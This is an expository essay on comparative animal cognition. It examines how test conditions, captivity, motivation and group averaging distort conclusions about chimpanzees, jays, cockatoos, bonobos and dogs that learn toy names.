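In 2007, researchers in Leipzig proposed that the size of the room explained the disagreement. Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli's arena measured 2.6 by 1.8 metres, about half the area of the original. The pieces of food were also closer together, 1.25 metres apart, because of an error in an early draft of the original paper. The Leipzig group suggested that the layout affects how intensely the animals compete. If a subordinate can get food just as easily by taking whichever piece is convenient, its choice is not evidence of what it knows.

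When the group tested this with other chimpanzees, subordinates preferred the hidden food in some spatial arrangements but not in others. The group had claimed that an obstacle was hiding the ability, and the chimpanzees showed the ability when the experimenters removed that obstacle.

Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli thought the distance between the pieces was unimportant, because the original chimpanzees had preferred hidden food even when the pieces were 50 centimetres apart. But they also pointed out that a wall in that experiment made the hidden piece physically easier for the subordinate to reach. Their procedure may have weakened the competition in another way. They released the dominant only after the subordinate had reached for food, whereas in the original experiment the dominant's door was already opening while the subordinate was on its way.

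Chimpanzees still fail some tests in a suitable set-up. In a later experiment with the same animals and nearly the same set-up, the Leipzig group varied whether the dominant chimpanzee could hear an experimenter put the food down. Subordinates were just as likely to reach for food that had made a noise as for food placed silently, although when alone they could use the noise to find it. However, an unfamiliar kind of clue might have hidden an understanding of what others can hear in this test too.

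The subordinates might have followed a learned rule, such as "food behind a solid object is safe", without any idea of seeing. Tomasello and Call (2006), in *Do chimpanzees know what others see*, object that each result needs a different rule, and that there is rarely evidence that the animals had the experiences needed to learn it. Karg and colleagues (2015) tried to exclude such rules by relying on the animals' own experience. They took the idea from an experiment in which infants tried on blindfolds, some of which they could see through when worn. Infants who had worn the opaque kind were less likely to follow the gaze of a blindfolded adult. In a comparable experiment, chimpanzees used their own experience to infer what a competitor could see.

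Call takes the middle position that chimpanzees may know what another animal can see, and use this knowledge in new situations, without any insight into what seeing is like for that animal. The competition experiments are fairly good evidence for this more modest ability. The begging experiments are weak evidence against it because they also required the chimpanzees to understand that a human wanted to help.

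### Six metres for apes, two for infants

Psychologists have often compared apes directly with children. In *The mismeasure of ape social cognition* (2017), Leavens, Bard and Hopkins claim that every direct comparison reporting human superiority had failed to match apes and humans on testing environment, test preparation, selection of subjects and procedure. The title alludes to *The Mismeasure of Man*, Stephen Jay Gould's 1981 critique of human intelligence testing.

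Leavens described a striking example to the anthropologist Barbara King, who reported it in NHPR's *A Failure Of Intelligence Testing, This Time With Chimpanzees*. A 2014 study examined whether infants and apes would ask a distant experimenter for more toys or food without leaving their place. The researchers took staying put as a sign of "common ground", an awareness of what both sides already know. Leavens and other colleagues later repeated part of the test with 166 chimpanzees at a shorter distance:

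| | Infants, 2014 | Apes, 2014 | Chimpanzees, later study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0.95 and 1.8 m | About 6 m | 1.5 m |
| Reward | Toys | Food | Food |
| Communicated without approaching | About half | None | About half of those that communicated |

All the apes in the 2014 study walked over to the experimenter and asked from there. Infants might also come closer if they could, because it is hard to make oneself understood from six metres away. The groups also differed in age, as the apes were 19 years old on average and the infants were one.

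The later result removes most of the reason to think the two species differ on this test. It does not show that chimpanzees have a sense of common ground, since an animal might stay put just because it is already close enough. Nor does it show that infants and chimpanzees would respond alike at six metres, which would require testing the infants at that distance.

Unequal conditions can make equally able groups pass a test at different rates. Suppose that 80% of infants and 80% of apes have an ability, and that nobody passes by luck. If the conditions cause 10% of the able infants and 50% of the able apes to fail, 72% of the infants and 40% of the apes will pass.

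### Following a pointing hand

Several of these differences occur in the object-choice task. An experimenter hides food in one of several containers, then points or looks at the right one, and the subject chooses a container. To succeed, the subject has to notice the gesture, connect it with a container and treat it as helpful information. Hare and colleagues wrote in 2001 that most chimpanzees had not used a person's gaze to find the food, although some had.

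Children are well prepared for this task because adults point things out to them every day. Even so, according to NHPR, they take about 18 months to follow a pointing gesture to a place behind them. Most of the apes had no comparable exposure to human gestures. A University of Portsmouth release, *Environment, more than evolution, might underlie human-ape differences in social cognition*, describes the comparison as between apes raised in institutions and children raised in western families.

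Apes also take such tests through the bars of a cage, while children share a room with the experimenter. The barrier may hide part of the gesture, keep the ape further from the containers or make it harder to indicate a choice. These are all auxiliary demands, and researchers cannot tell from an ape's score whether one of them or a lack of practice caused a failure. They could measure the effect of the barrier by testing children of the same age with and without bars. If the children scored lower with the bars, the barrier would probably explain part of the gap between children and apes. If they did not, lack of practice would become the more plausible cause, although bars might still affect apes in ways that they do not affect children.

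Hare and colleagues instead think the apes fail because a human is offering help with food, which is as unfamiliar to a chimpanzee in this task as in the begging test. If they are right, competition should help even if the apes get no further experience of pointing. Leavens (2014) maintains that apes easily make sense of human social signals when they have had roughly the opportunities that children have, in which case experience should help even if the experimenter remains cooperative.

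Leavens and colleagues suggest preparing apes before testing them, for example by exposing them to pointing for 18 months before a test that children pass at 18 months. This would fairly compare how the two species learn. But if the apes then passed, the training might have created the ability, as with the image-recognition networks retrained to classify by shape. The children's success has the same limitation, since they have also learned what pointing means.

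### Captive chimpanzees as stand-ins for the species

Christophe Boesch, a primatologist who studies wild chimpanzees, has a further objection to comparisons with captive apes. He asks whether Povinelli studied the cognition of "the chimpanzee" or only that of seven captive orphans living in a peer group (Boesch, 2020). He also criticised comparisons between apes and humans in 2007, and Tomasello and Call replied in 2008.

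In a reply quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tomasello and Call agree that fieldwork comes first, because it shows what animals do, but they argue that researchers need experiments to identify the cognitive skill behind the behaviour. The encyclopedia also cites them as saying that captive apes develop abilities that their wild relatives do not show, such as pointing and using sign language. Captivity can therefore add abilities as well as hide them. Researchers need comparisons within a single species to determine how far it does either.

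The reply is convincing when an experiment compares the same apes under two conditions. A captive subordinate chimpanzee has the same upbringing and cage whether the barrier in front of the food is opaque or transparent, so captivity alone cannot explain why it would treat the two barriers differently. Researchers observing wild chimpanzees can rarely make this comparison because they cannot control what a rival has seen.

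Good controls within each group do not make a comparison between apes and children fair, because the groups still differ in upbringing, being tested behind bars, the experimenter's species and familiarity with human gestures. Hare (2001), in *Can competitive paradigms increase the validity of experiments on primate social cognition?*, likewise separates using proper controls from choosing an appropriate setting. An experiment with excellent controls can still test apes in a setting where they do badly.

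Boesch's objection also applies more strongly to failures than to successes. If one group of captive chimpanzees knows what others can see, at least some chimpanzees can have this ability, but one group's failure doesn't show that chimpanzees with different lives lack it.

### Waiting for food and waiting for money

Leavens and colleagues criticised comparisons in which humans did better, but tests can also disadvantage humans. Alexandra Rosati and colleagues let chimpanzees and people choose between a smaller reward now and a larger one after a wait. When the reward was food, the chimpanzees waited about 70% of the time and the people about 20%. The people waited more often when the reward was money.

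People's low score on the food test probably reflects propensity more than ability. The food test alone would suggest that people are far less able to wait than chimpanzees, but their choices about money make this unlikely. Perhaps they were not hungry, or did not think a little extra food was worth the delay.

Both species chose between food now and more food later, but the same reward may not motivate them equally. A snack that hardly seems worth waiting for can make people seem less able than they are, just as a cage or a distance of six metres can for apes. Money would not solve this, because it has no comparable value for a chimpanzee. The best option may be to test each species with a reward that matters to it, although the rewards would then differ. Comparisons of people with language models have a similar problem, because the same instructions can make different demands on each.

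## The same problems given to captive and wild animals

Few researchers have given the same problem to captive and wild animals of the same species. McCune, Jablonski and colleagues (2019), in *Captive jays exhibit reduced problem-solving performance compared to wild conspecifics*, listed six earlier comparisons, only two of which tested the difference statistically. The captive animals did better in five of the six and equally well in the other, which doesn't fit the view that captivity generally lowers scores. In McCune and colleagues' own experiment, however, the wild jays did better than the captive ones.

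### Four comparisons

Mexican jays live in flocks of 5 to 25 birds. McCune and colleagues caught ten of them and kept them in pairs in large aviaries for up to three weeks. They also tested seven free-flying jays, each from a different flock. The puzzle was a log with four food compartments, each behind a transparent door that opened in a different way. After a jay had opened a door three times, the experimenters left that door open, so the maximum score was 12.

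The wild jays scored 8.4 on average and the captive jays 5.5. Four of the seven wild jays and three of the ten captive jays mastered all the doors. Wild jays opened doors for the first time at about seven times the rate of captive jays, but with so few birds, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.2 to 41 times.

McCune and colleagues found no significant difference between wild and captive jays in how long they took to open a door twice more after first opening it. This doesn't show that both groups learned equally fast. The best estimate was that wild jays learned at nearly twice the rate of captive ones, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 5.7 times the captive rate. The researchers acknowledge that the task was probably too easy to reveal differences in learning, because each door needed only one simple movement.

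The captive jays spent about as much of their time near the log as the wild jays, but they touched the doors less often, 110 times on average against 182. By a rough calculation from group averages, both groups opened a door about once in every 20 to 22 touches, which suggests that the captive birds tried less often but were no less skilful. McCune and colleagues suspect that the captive birds were busy watching for danger. A captive jay had one companion to share the lookout, while a wild jay could have up to nine. The researchers did not measure how often the birds looked around.

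*Cognition in the field* (Cauchoix, Hermer and colleagues, 2017) found no such gap in great tits. In a task called reversal learning, the birds pecked one of two lit keys for food. Once a bird had chosen correctly in nine of ten consecutive trials, the food switched to the other key and the bird had to give up its habit. Wild birds in France used automatic feeders that recognised each bird by a tag on its leg. Birds from nearby sites took the same test in aviaries, after a week to settle in and a period without food before each session. In both groups, 59% of the birds that landed on the device completed the first reversal (20 of 34 wild birds and 17 of 29 captive ones). Their learning curves were also very similar.

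The match in completion rates depends on which wild birds are counted. Every captive bird landed on the device, but 20 of the 54 wild birds ringed locally never did. If all 54 are counted, the wild birds' success rate is 37%. Cauchoix and colleagues reasonably excluded those 20 because some had probably died or moved away since ringing, but this also excluded any bird that was present and ignored the device.

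Benson-Amram and colleagues (2013) gave the same puzzle box to captive and wild spotted hyenas, and those born in a research facility did better than the wild ones. McCune and colleagues think the captive hyenas probably did better because they had much more experience with unfamiliar human-made objects.

In the fourth comparison, Rössler, Mioduszewska and colleagues (2020) tested Goffin's cockatoos, which are small Indonesian parrots, on 20 puzzles (*Using an Innovation Arena to compare wild-caught and laboratory Goffin's cockatoos*). Most of the laboratory birds worked at the puzzles, while most of the wild-caught birds did not. Among the birds that worked at them, the two groups solved a similar number.

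| Species and task | Captive group | Wild group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican jays, log with four doors | 10, held for up to three weeks | 7, free-flying | Wild birds solved more; no clear difference in learning |
| Great tits, reversal learning | 29, held for three weeks | 34, free-flying | No clear difference |
| Goffin's cockatoos, 20 puzzles | 11, raised in captivity | 8, caught and held temporarily | More captive birds took part; similar success among those that did |
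| Spotted hyenas, puzzle box | Raised in captivity | Free-living | Captive animals did better |

"Captive" means different things in these studies. The jays and tits were recently caught wild birds, while the hyenas and laboratory cockatoos had grown up among people. Recent capture may cause stress without giving an animal any useful experience, so it could lower scores even if long captivity raises them. The four results are consistent with this, but they are weak evidence because they come from different species and tasks.

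### Why the scores might differ

Fear of the apparatus probably explains little of the difference in these two studies. Long-term captives should be less afraid of a puzzle box because they are used to human things, but the experimenters got the jays and cockatoos used to the apparatus and began testing only when the birds would eat from it. Jays that had been bolder towards a new object in an earlier test were also no better at opening the doors. A recently caught jay may still have been nervous about its surroundings, however.

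Captive animals also have more energy and spare time. *Exploring the role of individual learning in animal tool-use* lists safety, regular meals and the absence of predators among the reasons researchers have given for why animals use tools more in captivity. Regular meals can also make an animal less willing to work for food. The wild jays worked readily for peanuts, but the captive jays rarely came to the log for them because they had hidden peanuts from earlier meals around the aviary. McCune and colleagues used live worms as bait for the captive jays instead.

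In all three bird studies, the two groups worked for different food. The tits received sunflower seeds in the wild and pieces of mealworm in captivity. Wild-caught cockatoos received corn, and laboratory cockatoos received cashews. As in the waiting tests with chimpanzees and people, different rewards make the comparison less exact.

Changes much smaller than the difference between a cage and a forest may affect scores. Vincze, Kačergytė and colleagues (2024), in *Are comparable studies really comparable?*, tested 66 captive great tits that had to pull up a string or remove a plug to get a worm. Over the years, the researchers changed details such as the size and height of a tube and the number of perches in the cage, mostly without meaning to. The birds' responses differed a great deal between years, apparently because of these changes.

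Experience with human-made objects probably explains the hyenas' result, and it may have helped the laboratory cockatoos with one puzzle, in which a bird had to press a bolt to release the food. This puzzle was the fourth-easiest for the laboratory birds but only the eleventh-easiest for the wild-caught ones. All the laboratory birds had used sticks to push out food in earlier experiments. For most other puzzles, the order of difficulty was similar in both groups.

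How researchers choose their animals can also create a difference. McCune and colleagues could catch only jays willing to walk into a trap. For the wild group, they used the first bird in each flock to touch the log after they had closed the doors. They argue that both methods selected bold birds. But the first bird at a closed puzzle may also be the keenest solver in its flock, which would have given the wild group an advantage. Testing the same birds in both settings, with half of them starting in each, would avoid this problem.

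### Willing cockatoos and able cockatoos

Rössler and colleagues arranged 20 transparent puzzle boxes in a semicircle. Each box had a piece of food inside and required a different movement to open. Each bird had 20 minutes per session, and its sessions continued until it had gone five in a row without solving a new puzzle, or ten in a row without solving any.

Some birds started on the boxes at once, and others hardly approached them. If a bird touched nothing in the first three minutes, the experimenters used food to draw its attention to the boxes. They called a bird "motivated" if it never needed this help. Ten of the 11 laboratory birds were motivated, but only three of the eight wild-caught birds were.

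A difference in motivation alone can produce a large gap between group averages. Suppose that every motivated bird solves 12 puzzles and every unmotivated bird solves one. The laboratory group would average 11 and the wild-caught group about 5 only because more of the laboratory birds were motivated. Someone who saw only the averages might conclude that growing up in a laboratory had doubled the birds' ability.

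To separate motivation from ability, Rössler and colleagues combined several measures of behaviour, such as time spent near the boxes and the number of boxes touched, into two summary measures. They used a statistical model to test whether laboratory and wild-caught birds with the same values on these measures were equally likely to solve a puzzle, and found no significant difference. The laboratory birds' odds were an estimated 0.9 times those of the wild-caught birds, but the confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 3, so a sizeable difference in either direction remains possible.

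The model's measures of motivation include how often a bird touched boxes it had already solved and how many boxes it touched without solving them. Both depend partly on success, so comparing birds with equal values on them may have removed part of the difference in ability that the researchers were looking for.

The comparison of motivated birds is easier to interpret. The three motivated wild-caught birds found about as many solutions as the ten motivated laboratory birds, and at the same rate, although they had never seen such puzzles before. A cockatoo therefore does not need a laboratory upbringing to solve them. The other five wild-caught birds may still have been less able than these three, since a bird that cannot work out how to open a box may lose interest in it. Most of the unmotivated birds did solve at least one puzzle, so they could see the food and sometimes get it.

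Rössler and colleagues suggest that the laboratory birds were keener because years of experiments had taught them to expect food from an apparatus. Many captive parrots also work for food even when the same food is freely available. The study cannot separate the effect of captivity from that of earlier experiments, so the researchers propose testing laboratory-raised birds that have never taken part in an experiment.

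An animal's motivation may also depend on the task. *What animals do not do or fail to find* (Janmaat, 2019) describes an experiment in which marmosets and squirrel monkeys had to remember where food was hidden. They did far worse with two possible places than with nine. Perhaps they tried less hard with two places because a guess would succeed half the time.

### What wild animals fail to find

Researchers can also study what animals know without tests, by watching them in the wild. The main difficulty is that the same behaviour can have several causes. A chimpanzee that walks straight to a tree full of ripe fruit may remember the tree, but it may also smell the fruit or hear other animals feeding. Janmaat, who studies how wild primates search for food, gets round this by recording the trees an animal checks without finding fruit and those it passes by.

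Her team followed five female chimpanzees in the Taï National Park in Côte d'Ivoire for 275 days, in periods when food was scarce. Of the trees the chimpanzees inspected, 38% had no fruit in the crown or on the ground. Fruit could not have attracted them to these trees, so their looking up into the branches suggests that they expected to find some. They were more likely to inspect empty trees of species in which many trees fruit at the same time, so that one fruiting tree is a good sign that others have fruit too. This held after the team accounted for how common fruit-bearing trees of each species were. Janmaat concludes that chimpanzees keep track of the proportion of trees in fruit.

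In an earlier study of mangabeys, a kind of African monkey, Janmaat's team mapped trees with and without fruit before following a group for up to 100 days. Some trees were empty because the monkeys had already eaten the fruit, and others because the fruit had not yet appeared. The monkeys avoided the trees they had emptied. Since neither kind of tree had fruit, the best explanation is that the monkeys remembered where they had already eaten.

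Chimpanzees also seem to plan their mornings. They left their sleeping nests earlier when they were going to eat figs, which other animals quickly finish, but only if the fig tree was far away. As a result, they reached distant and nearby figs at about the same time. Chimpanzees that ate other fruit had not visited any fig trees first, which suggests that they had not simply arrived too late for the figs and eaten something else.

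These observations are good evidence that the animals used information they could not see or smell at that moment, but weaker evidence of how they did so. A chimpanzee might keep track of proportions, or it might have learned that it often finds fruit when it looks up into a certain kind of tree. Janmaat took account of the number of fruiting trees, but this does not separate the two explanations, because a learned habit could also depend on how often the chimpanzee finds fruit. Captive chimpanzees have since distinguished between proportions of food items in experiments, which supports her view.

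Observers also do not know everything a wild animal has experienced. A chimpanzee might have learned from past mornings when to leave for a particular tree. Janmaat thinks this unlikely, because the Taï chimpanzees slept in a new place 98% of the time and a fig tree was empty after about two visits. She adds that researchers rarely know a zoo animal's full history either. Still, an experimenter can give every animal the same new problem and decide which cues are available. An observer has to measure the cues and allow for them afterwards, and may miss one, such as a faint smell or a companion's movements. Owners' reports about what their dogs understand have the same weakness.

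Field observation is especially useful for designing fairer tests. In early laboratory experiments, monkeys seemed to remember only a few food locations for a short time. They often had a single chance to learn many locations and had to recall them soon afterwards. Wild primates, however, usually find new food sources one at a time, a day or more apart. When two researchers introduced new locations to tamarins one at a time, with 24 hours between learning and testing, the monkeys learned each one in a single trial. They remembered up to 30 locations, and for as long as 77 days.

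### Tools that appear mainly in captivity

Watching animals only in the wild can also lead researchers to underestimate them. Haslam (2013), in *'Captivity bias' in animal tool use*, introduced the term "captivity bias" for the finding that captive animals may use tools more often, and in more ways, than wild animals of the same species. He reasoned that this difference, if real, could lead to such underestimates, but he called that conclusion speculative.

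Observers have recorded only 13 kinds of tool use in wild bonobos, mostly for social purposes or personal care. A few have used a leaf or a fruit husk to drink, but wild bonobos do not regularly use tools to get at food. In *Bonobos innovate, plan, and transmit tool use*, Zanutto, Funkhouser and colleagues (2026) gave 48 bonobos in a Congolese sanctuary a log with narrow tubes of peanut butter they could not reach with their fingers. Nobody had seen these bonobos use sticks to extract food before.

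For the first four days, the researchers supplied no tools. Eleven of the 20 bonobos in one group nevertheless used tools successfully, but only two of the 27 in the other group used any. Later, the researchers left sticks beside the log and then put them into the tubes. By the end, 34 of the 48 bonobos had used tools, and 28 had arrived at least once with a stick or material to make one.

A stick left in a tube nearly shows the solution, so the final figure partly reflects help from the experimenters. The bonobos that used tools in the first four days had no such help. But many of the sanctuary's bonobos were orphans raised by people, and some already cracked nuts with tools. Among the young bonobos, those raised by people used tools more than those raised by their mothers. The experiment shows that bonobos can develop this skill in a suitable environment, but not that wild adults already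 have it.

Zanutto and colleagues suggest that wild bonobos rarely use tools because they lack the social and ecological conditions that encourage it. Like chimpanzees, wild bonobos have termite mounds and army ants within reach, but they do not fish for the insects with sticks, so a shortage of suitable prey does not seem to explain why they rarely use tools. *Chimpanzees and bonobos differ in intrinsic motivation for tool use* attributes the difference between the two species to how much they want to handle objects. If this is right, field records of tool use measure propensity as well as ability, as the cockatoos' scores did.

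Field records can also change. *Habitual tool use innovated by free-living New Zealand kea* reports that wild parrots began using tools. It describes two conditions that encourage tool use in any species: a scarcity of other food, or the presence of food that an animal can get only, or more easily, with a tool. Zanutto's log provided the second condition. Offering the same log to wild bonobos, first without sticks and then with them, would help show whether they lack the skill or only a reason to use it.

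## Dogs that learn object names, and what a group average hides

Many owners say their dogs know the names of toys, and a few dogs do know dozens. But most dogs do no better than chance when researchers ask them to fetch a toy by name. Reports of a talented dog need checking, because an owner can help the dog without realizing it. Group results also need careful reading, because one dog may differ completely from the rest.

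### From owners' reports to controlled tests

In the early 1900s Wilhelm von Osten, a retired teacher in Berlin, exhibited a horse called Clever Hans that answered sums by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst explained in 1907 how Hans did it. Hans was usually right if he could see a questioner who knew the answer, and he failed if the questioner did not know it or stood out of sight. Questioners leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans stopped tapping when they straightened up at the right number. Neither von Osten nor the other questioners knew they were giving a signal, so even an honest owner can cue an animal this way.

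A dog asked for its ball could likewise find it by following its owner's eyes or a slight turn of the body. Researchers therefore usually put the toys where the owner cannot see them. In *A citizen science model turns anecdotes into evidence*, Dror, Miklósi and colleagues (2023) describe a five-year search for dogs that knew the names of toys, which used this control. They appealed for dogs through social media and the press. Owners first tested their own dogs, following written instructions and a video guide, and sent in a recording. The researchers then supervised a second test online and chose the order in which the owner asked for the toys. One camera showed the owner, and another showed the toys in a different room.

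The search found 41 dogs that fetched the right toy significantly more often than chance. They showed that they knew 29 names on average, with a range from 5 to 86. More than half were border collies, and the others included Labradors, Pomeranians, a Shih Tzu and a Pekingese. The researchers call such dogs "gifted word learners". Of the 35 owners who completed a questionnaire, 26 began deliberately teaching names only after noticing that their dog already knew several.

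The search turned owners' stories into evidence about particular dogs, but it cannot show how common such dogs are or how often owners are mistaken. Owners with doubts about their dog probably never applied. The test also included only one request for each toy, so a dog that knew two or three names had little chance of passing. This may partly explain why the gifted dogs had such large vocabularies and seemed so different from other dogs.

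### One dog in 34

In *Word learning dogs (Canis familiaris) provide an animal model*, Fugazza, Dror and colleagues (2021) tried to teach toy names to 34 family dogs (15 puppies and 19 adults) that liked fetching toys but knew none by name. Six border collies that already knew at least 15 toy names had the same training. For three months, the owners held several short play sessions a day, showing, throwing and tugging a toy while repeating its name. A trainer coached them every week. Each dog took a monthly test of 12 trials. In each trial, it had to fetch the named toy from a choice of two, in a place its owner could not see.

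The published average for the 34 dogs after the first month was about 54%, when guessing would give 50%. One of them, a border collie called Oliva, was right every time. She learned 10 names that month and 11 more in the next, after which she died. None of the other 33 dogs learned even the first two. The published average appears to leave Oliva out, since the researchers' calculation of how far she stood from the group works only if it does. Including her raises the average to about 55%, and from either figure one might conclude that ordinary dogs learn almost nothing in a month. All six experienced dogs passed, as Oliva did, and they learned about seven new names a month.

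Luck is an unlikely explanation for Oliva's 12 out of 12. A guessing dog would get that score once in 4,096 attempts on average, so the chance of seeing it even once among 34 guessing dogs is below 1%. The other dogs' scores had a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, compared with about 14 expected from guessing alone in a test of this length, so there is no sign of a second able dog.

Fugazza and colleagues had expected the ability to vary continuously and puppies to have an advantage. They found neither, and concluded that a few dogs have a talent that most dogs lack, much as a few people have absolute pitch. They considered several other explanations for the failures. Poor motivation is unlikely because the dogs fetched a toy on every trial. Unskilled owners are also an unlikely cause, because at least ten of the owners of the 34 dogs were trainers or dog experts, compared with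 one of the owners of the six experienced dogs. A faulty training method is unlikely too, because the method worked for seven dogs.

The experienced dogs might have done well because they had learned names before. Only Oliva is evidence against this. Her owner had asked to take part because she thought Oliva listened to speech in an unusual way, so one in 34 may overstate how common the talent is. Another 13 dogs left before the first test, and Fugazza and colleagues suspect that many owners gave up because their dogs kept failing.

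Fugazza, Andics and colleagues (2021), in *Rapid learning of object names in dogs*, gave 20 other family dogs much less training. The dogs heard each new name four times during play and then chose between two toys. Over 24 trials they averaged 49.8%, and every dog got between 10 and 13 right. If they had been choosing at random, their scores would probably have ranged from about 7 to 17. Many of them fetched the same toy every time, which guarantees a score of exactly half when the owner asks for both toys equally often. The average is close to every dog's score, but it wrongly suggests that they were all guessing.

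Two gifted dogs passed the same test, with 17 out of 24 and 15 out of 20, but failed it when they had met the new toys in a different way. In the version they failed, the owner put one new toy among seven familiar ones and asked for it by a new name, so that a dog could find it by elimination. One of the dogs, Whisky, picked out the new toy in all 40 trials. When she then had to choose between two such toys by name, she was right only 8 times out of 20. She had got her perfect score by ruling out the toys she knew, and her low score didn't reflect her ability to learn names quickly in play.

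### Averages that fit no animal

An average can misrepresent the course of learning as well as its result. Suppose that ten animals are learning to choose between two options. Each guesses until it works out the rule, and from then on it is always right. On day 1 they are all guessing, and on each later day one more animal works out the rule:

| Day | Animals scoring 50% | Animals scoring 100% | Group average |
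|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 50% |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 60% |
| 6 | 5 | 5 | 75% |
| 9 | 2 | 8 | 90% |
| 11 | 0 | 10 | 100% |

The average rises steadily by 5 percentage points a day, although no animal ever improves by 5 points or scores 75%. In general:

average on day t = 50% + 50% × F(t)

F(t) is the share of animals that have learned the rule by day t, so the shape of the curve depends only on when the animals learn. If most of them learn around the middle of the experiment, the curve has the S shape that people often take as a sign of gradual learning. Ten animals that each improved by 5 points a day would produce the same averages as the ten in the table.

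Psychologists have long known about this problem. Moore and Kuchibhotla quote a warning from the 1930s that only the study of individuals gives valid information about behaviour. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* (Smith and Ell, 2015) summarises William Estes's 1956 argument that an average curve could come from an infinite variety of individual curves, so it generally cannot reveal their form. In 2004 Gallistel and colleagues found that the curves of individual animals typically rose abruptly in several standard learning tasks.

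Smith and Ell demonstrate a remedy called a backward learning curve. The researcher finds when each subject began to perform well, lines the subjects up at that point, and then averages them, instead of averaging them all from the first day of training. In one experiment, people learned to sort striped patterns into two categories by a simple rule. Their accuracy jumped by 40 percentage points from one block of six trials to the next.

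This method can exaggerate a jump, because the block just before the chosen point must have a low score; otherwise the good run would have started earlier. Smith and Ell simulated learners whose true accuracy was known and found that the exaggeration was negligible for a jump as large as the one they observed. Standard models of gradual learning could not reproduce the jump. The result applies to tasks that people solve by finding a rule, and other skills may well improve gradually in every learner.

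Averaging over trials can hide a jump within a single animal too. If an animal works out the rule halfway through a session and goes from 50% to 100% correct, its score for the session is 75%. Some differences in when animals seem to learn also come from the test itself, since the mice in the two-tone experiment varied much less when no reward was available.

### When an average is the right summary

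An average is the right summary when the question is about the group. To compare two training methods, a researcher can assign each dog to one at random and compare the two groups' average scores. The difference estimates how much switching methods would change the average score of similar dogs, even if no single dog's score would change by that amount.

Averages can also reveal a weak effect that tests of individuals miss. In *Investigating responses to object-labels in the domestic dog (Canis familiaris)*, Kőszegi, Fugazza and colleagues (2023) tested 20 dogs whose owners said they knew about five object names on average. The dogs had to fetch or look at one of two familiar objects. Only one dog, Demi, was reliably above chance, with 10 correct out of 12 when fetching. But as a group, the dogs chose correctly about 59% of the time according to the researchers' statistical model, which was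 very unlikely to be luck. The result remained significant without Demi. Hiding the objects from the owner behind a panel in half the trials made no measurable difference, so the dogs were probably not relying on the kind of signals Hans used.

With only 12 fetching trials, a dog with slight knowledge would usually fail. A dog with a true success rate of 60% has only an 8% chance of getting at least 10 out of 12, so one or two of 20 such dogs would pass on average. One pass among 20 dogs could therefore mean that all of them had weak knowledge, or that some knew a fair amount and others nothing.

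Even the 59% may understate what the dogs knew. Eleven of the 20 consistently preferred one object when fetching, and a dog that always brings the ball scores 50% however well it knows both names. The owners praised their dogs for fetching either object, so a dog had little reason to leave its favourite behind. Kőszegi and colleagues accept that individual dogs may have failed because of such preferences rather than because they didn't know the names.

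Researchers can examine these possibilities only if studies publish individual results. Thornton and Lukas, in *Individual variation in cognitive performance*, found such results in only 68 of 118 studies of animal cognition. In the studies that tested whether animals could choose a suitable tool or other object, a quarter of the animals that failed had not made a single correct choice. They were probably following the wrong cue every time rather than guessing. If a group contained equal numbers of these animals and animals that were always right, its average would be 50%, and the whole group would seem to be guessing.

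Thornton and Lukas also warn against the opposite mistake of judging a species by its best performer. They imagine alien scientists who test how well 20 people swim in London during the 2012 Olympics, happen to include the champion Michael Phelps, and conclude that humans evolved to live in water. Oliva's success is good evidence that a dog can learn toy names without earlier practice, but it provides almost no information about what the next dog will do. The share of dogs that pass is a better guide to that.

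### Brain recordings from ordinary dogs

To fetch a toy by name, a dog has to know the name, remember it on the way to the toys, compare them and leave its favourite behind. Marianna Boros, one of the researchers who tried to test dogs without these extra demands, told Discover Magazine that her own dog cares about only one ball, and that dogs may know a word without understanding the task.

In their experiment, published in 2024, Boros, Lilla Magyari and colleagues used electroencephalography (EEG), which measures the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the head. According to Popular Science's *New evidence suggests dogs may ‘picture’ objects in their minds*, each dog faced its owner through a window that could turn opaque. The dog heard a recording of the owner naming a familiar toy. The window then cleared to show the owner holding either that toy or a different one.

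The dogs' brains responded differently to the wrong toy, mainly between 200 and 600 milliseconds after it appeared. People show a similar response, the N400, which peaks at about 400 milliseconds and is larger when a word and an object do not match. The difference in the dogs was greater for the words that owners said their dogs knew best. Excitement at the owner's voice alone would not explain why the dogs responded differently to the two toys.

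In Eötvös Loránd University's *Your Dog Understands that Some Words ‘Stand For’ Objects, New Study Shows* (2024), Boros concludes that the ability is generally present in dogs, not just in exceptional ones. The evidence for this wider claim is weaker. The researchers recruited only dogs that, in their owners' opinion, knew at least three object words. They started with 27 dogs and excluded nine from the analysis, mainly because those dogs moved too much. The average difference across the remaining 18 could also come from only some of them.

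The researchers also report that the brain response did not depend on how many object words a dog knew. But with 18 dogs, a simple correlation has to reach about 0.47 to be significant, so they could easily have missed a moderate link. In an earlier brain-scan study, *Awake fMRI Reveals Brain Regions for Novel Word Detection in Dogs* (2018), Prichard, Cook and colleagues trained 12 dogs to fetch two objects by name. The scans showed different brain activity for the two names in only some of the dogs. Scans can miss such differences, so the other dogs may still have known the names.

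*Dogs as a model to study the emergence of concept manipulation skills*, a paper from the EEG group's laboratory, presents the EEG result as revealing an ability that behavioural tests had missed. The failures it cites include those of the 33 dogs that trained with Oliva, but those dogs knew no toy names at the start and failed to learn two new ones in three months. The dogs in the EEG experiment heard words they had probably known for a long time. Ordinary dogs might pick up a few names over years at home and still be very slow to learn new ones, so both results could be correct.

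The brain response is good evidence that these dogs connect certain words with certain toys. The linguist Colin Phillips told Popular Science that this was impressive but not very surprising, and he was not entirely convinced that the dogs had called up a mental image of the toy. The response also falls short of the ability that the fetching test measures, because a dog could notice that the wrong toy has appeared and still be unable to use a name to choose among several toys. Kőszegi's dogs showed the same weak knowledge in their behaviour, looking at the named object for 0.62 seconds on average and at the other one for 0.46 seconds.

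The most reasonable conclusion is that some ordinary dogs know a few object words better than their fetching suggests, but that most lack the gifted dogs' ability to learn new names quickly. Poor hearing or a general inability to learn words cannot explain this, because dogs in an earlier experiment that Kőszegi and colleagues cite learned commands for actions but failed to learn object names in four months. A direct test would be to record the brain activity of dogs like Oliva's 33 companions after their training. If their brains responded when the wrong one of the two toys appeared, that would mean the dogs had learned the names and the fetching test had missed it.

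### What gifted dogs do differently

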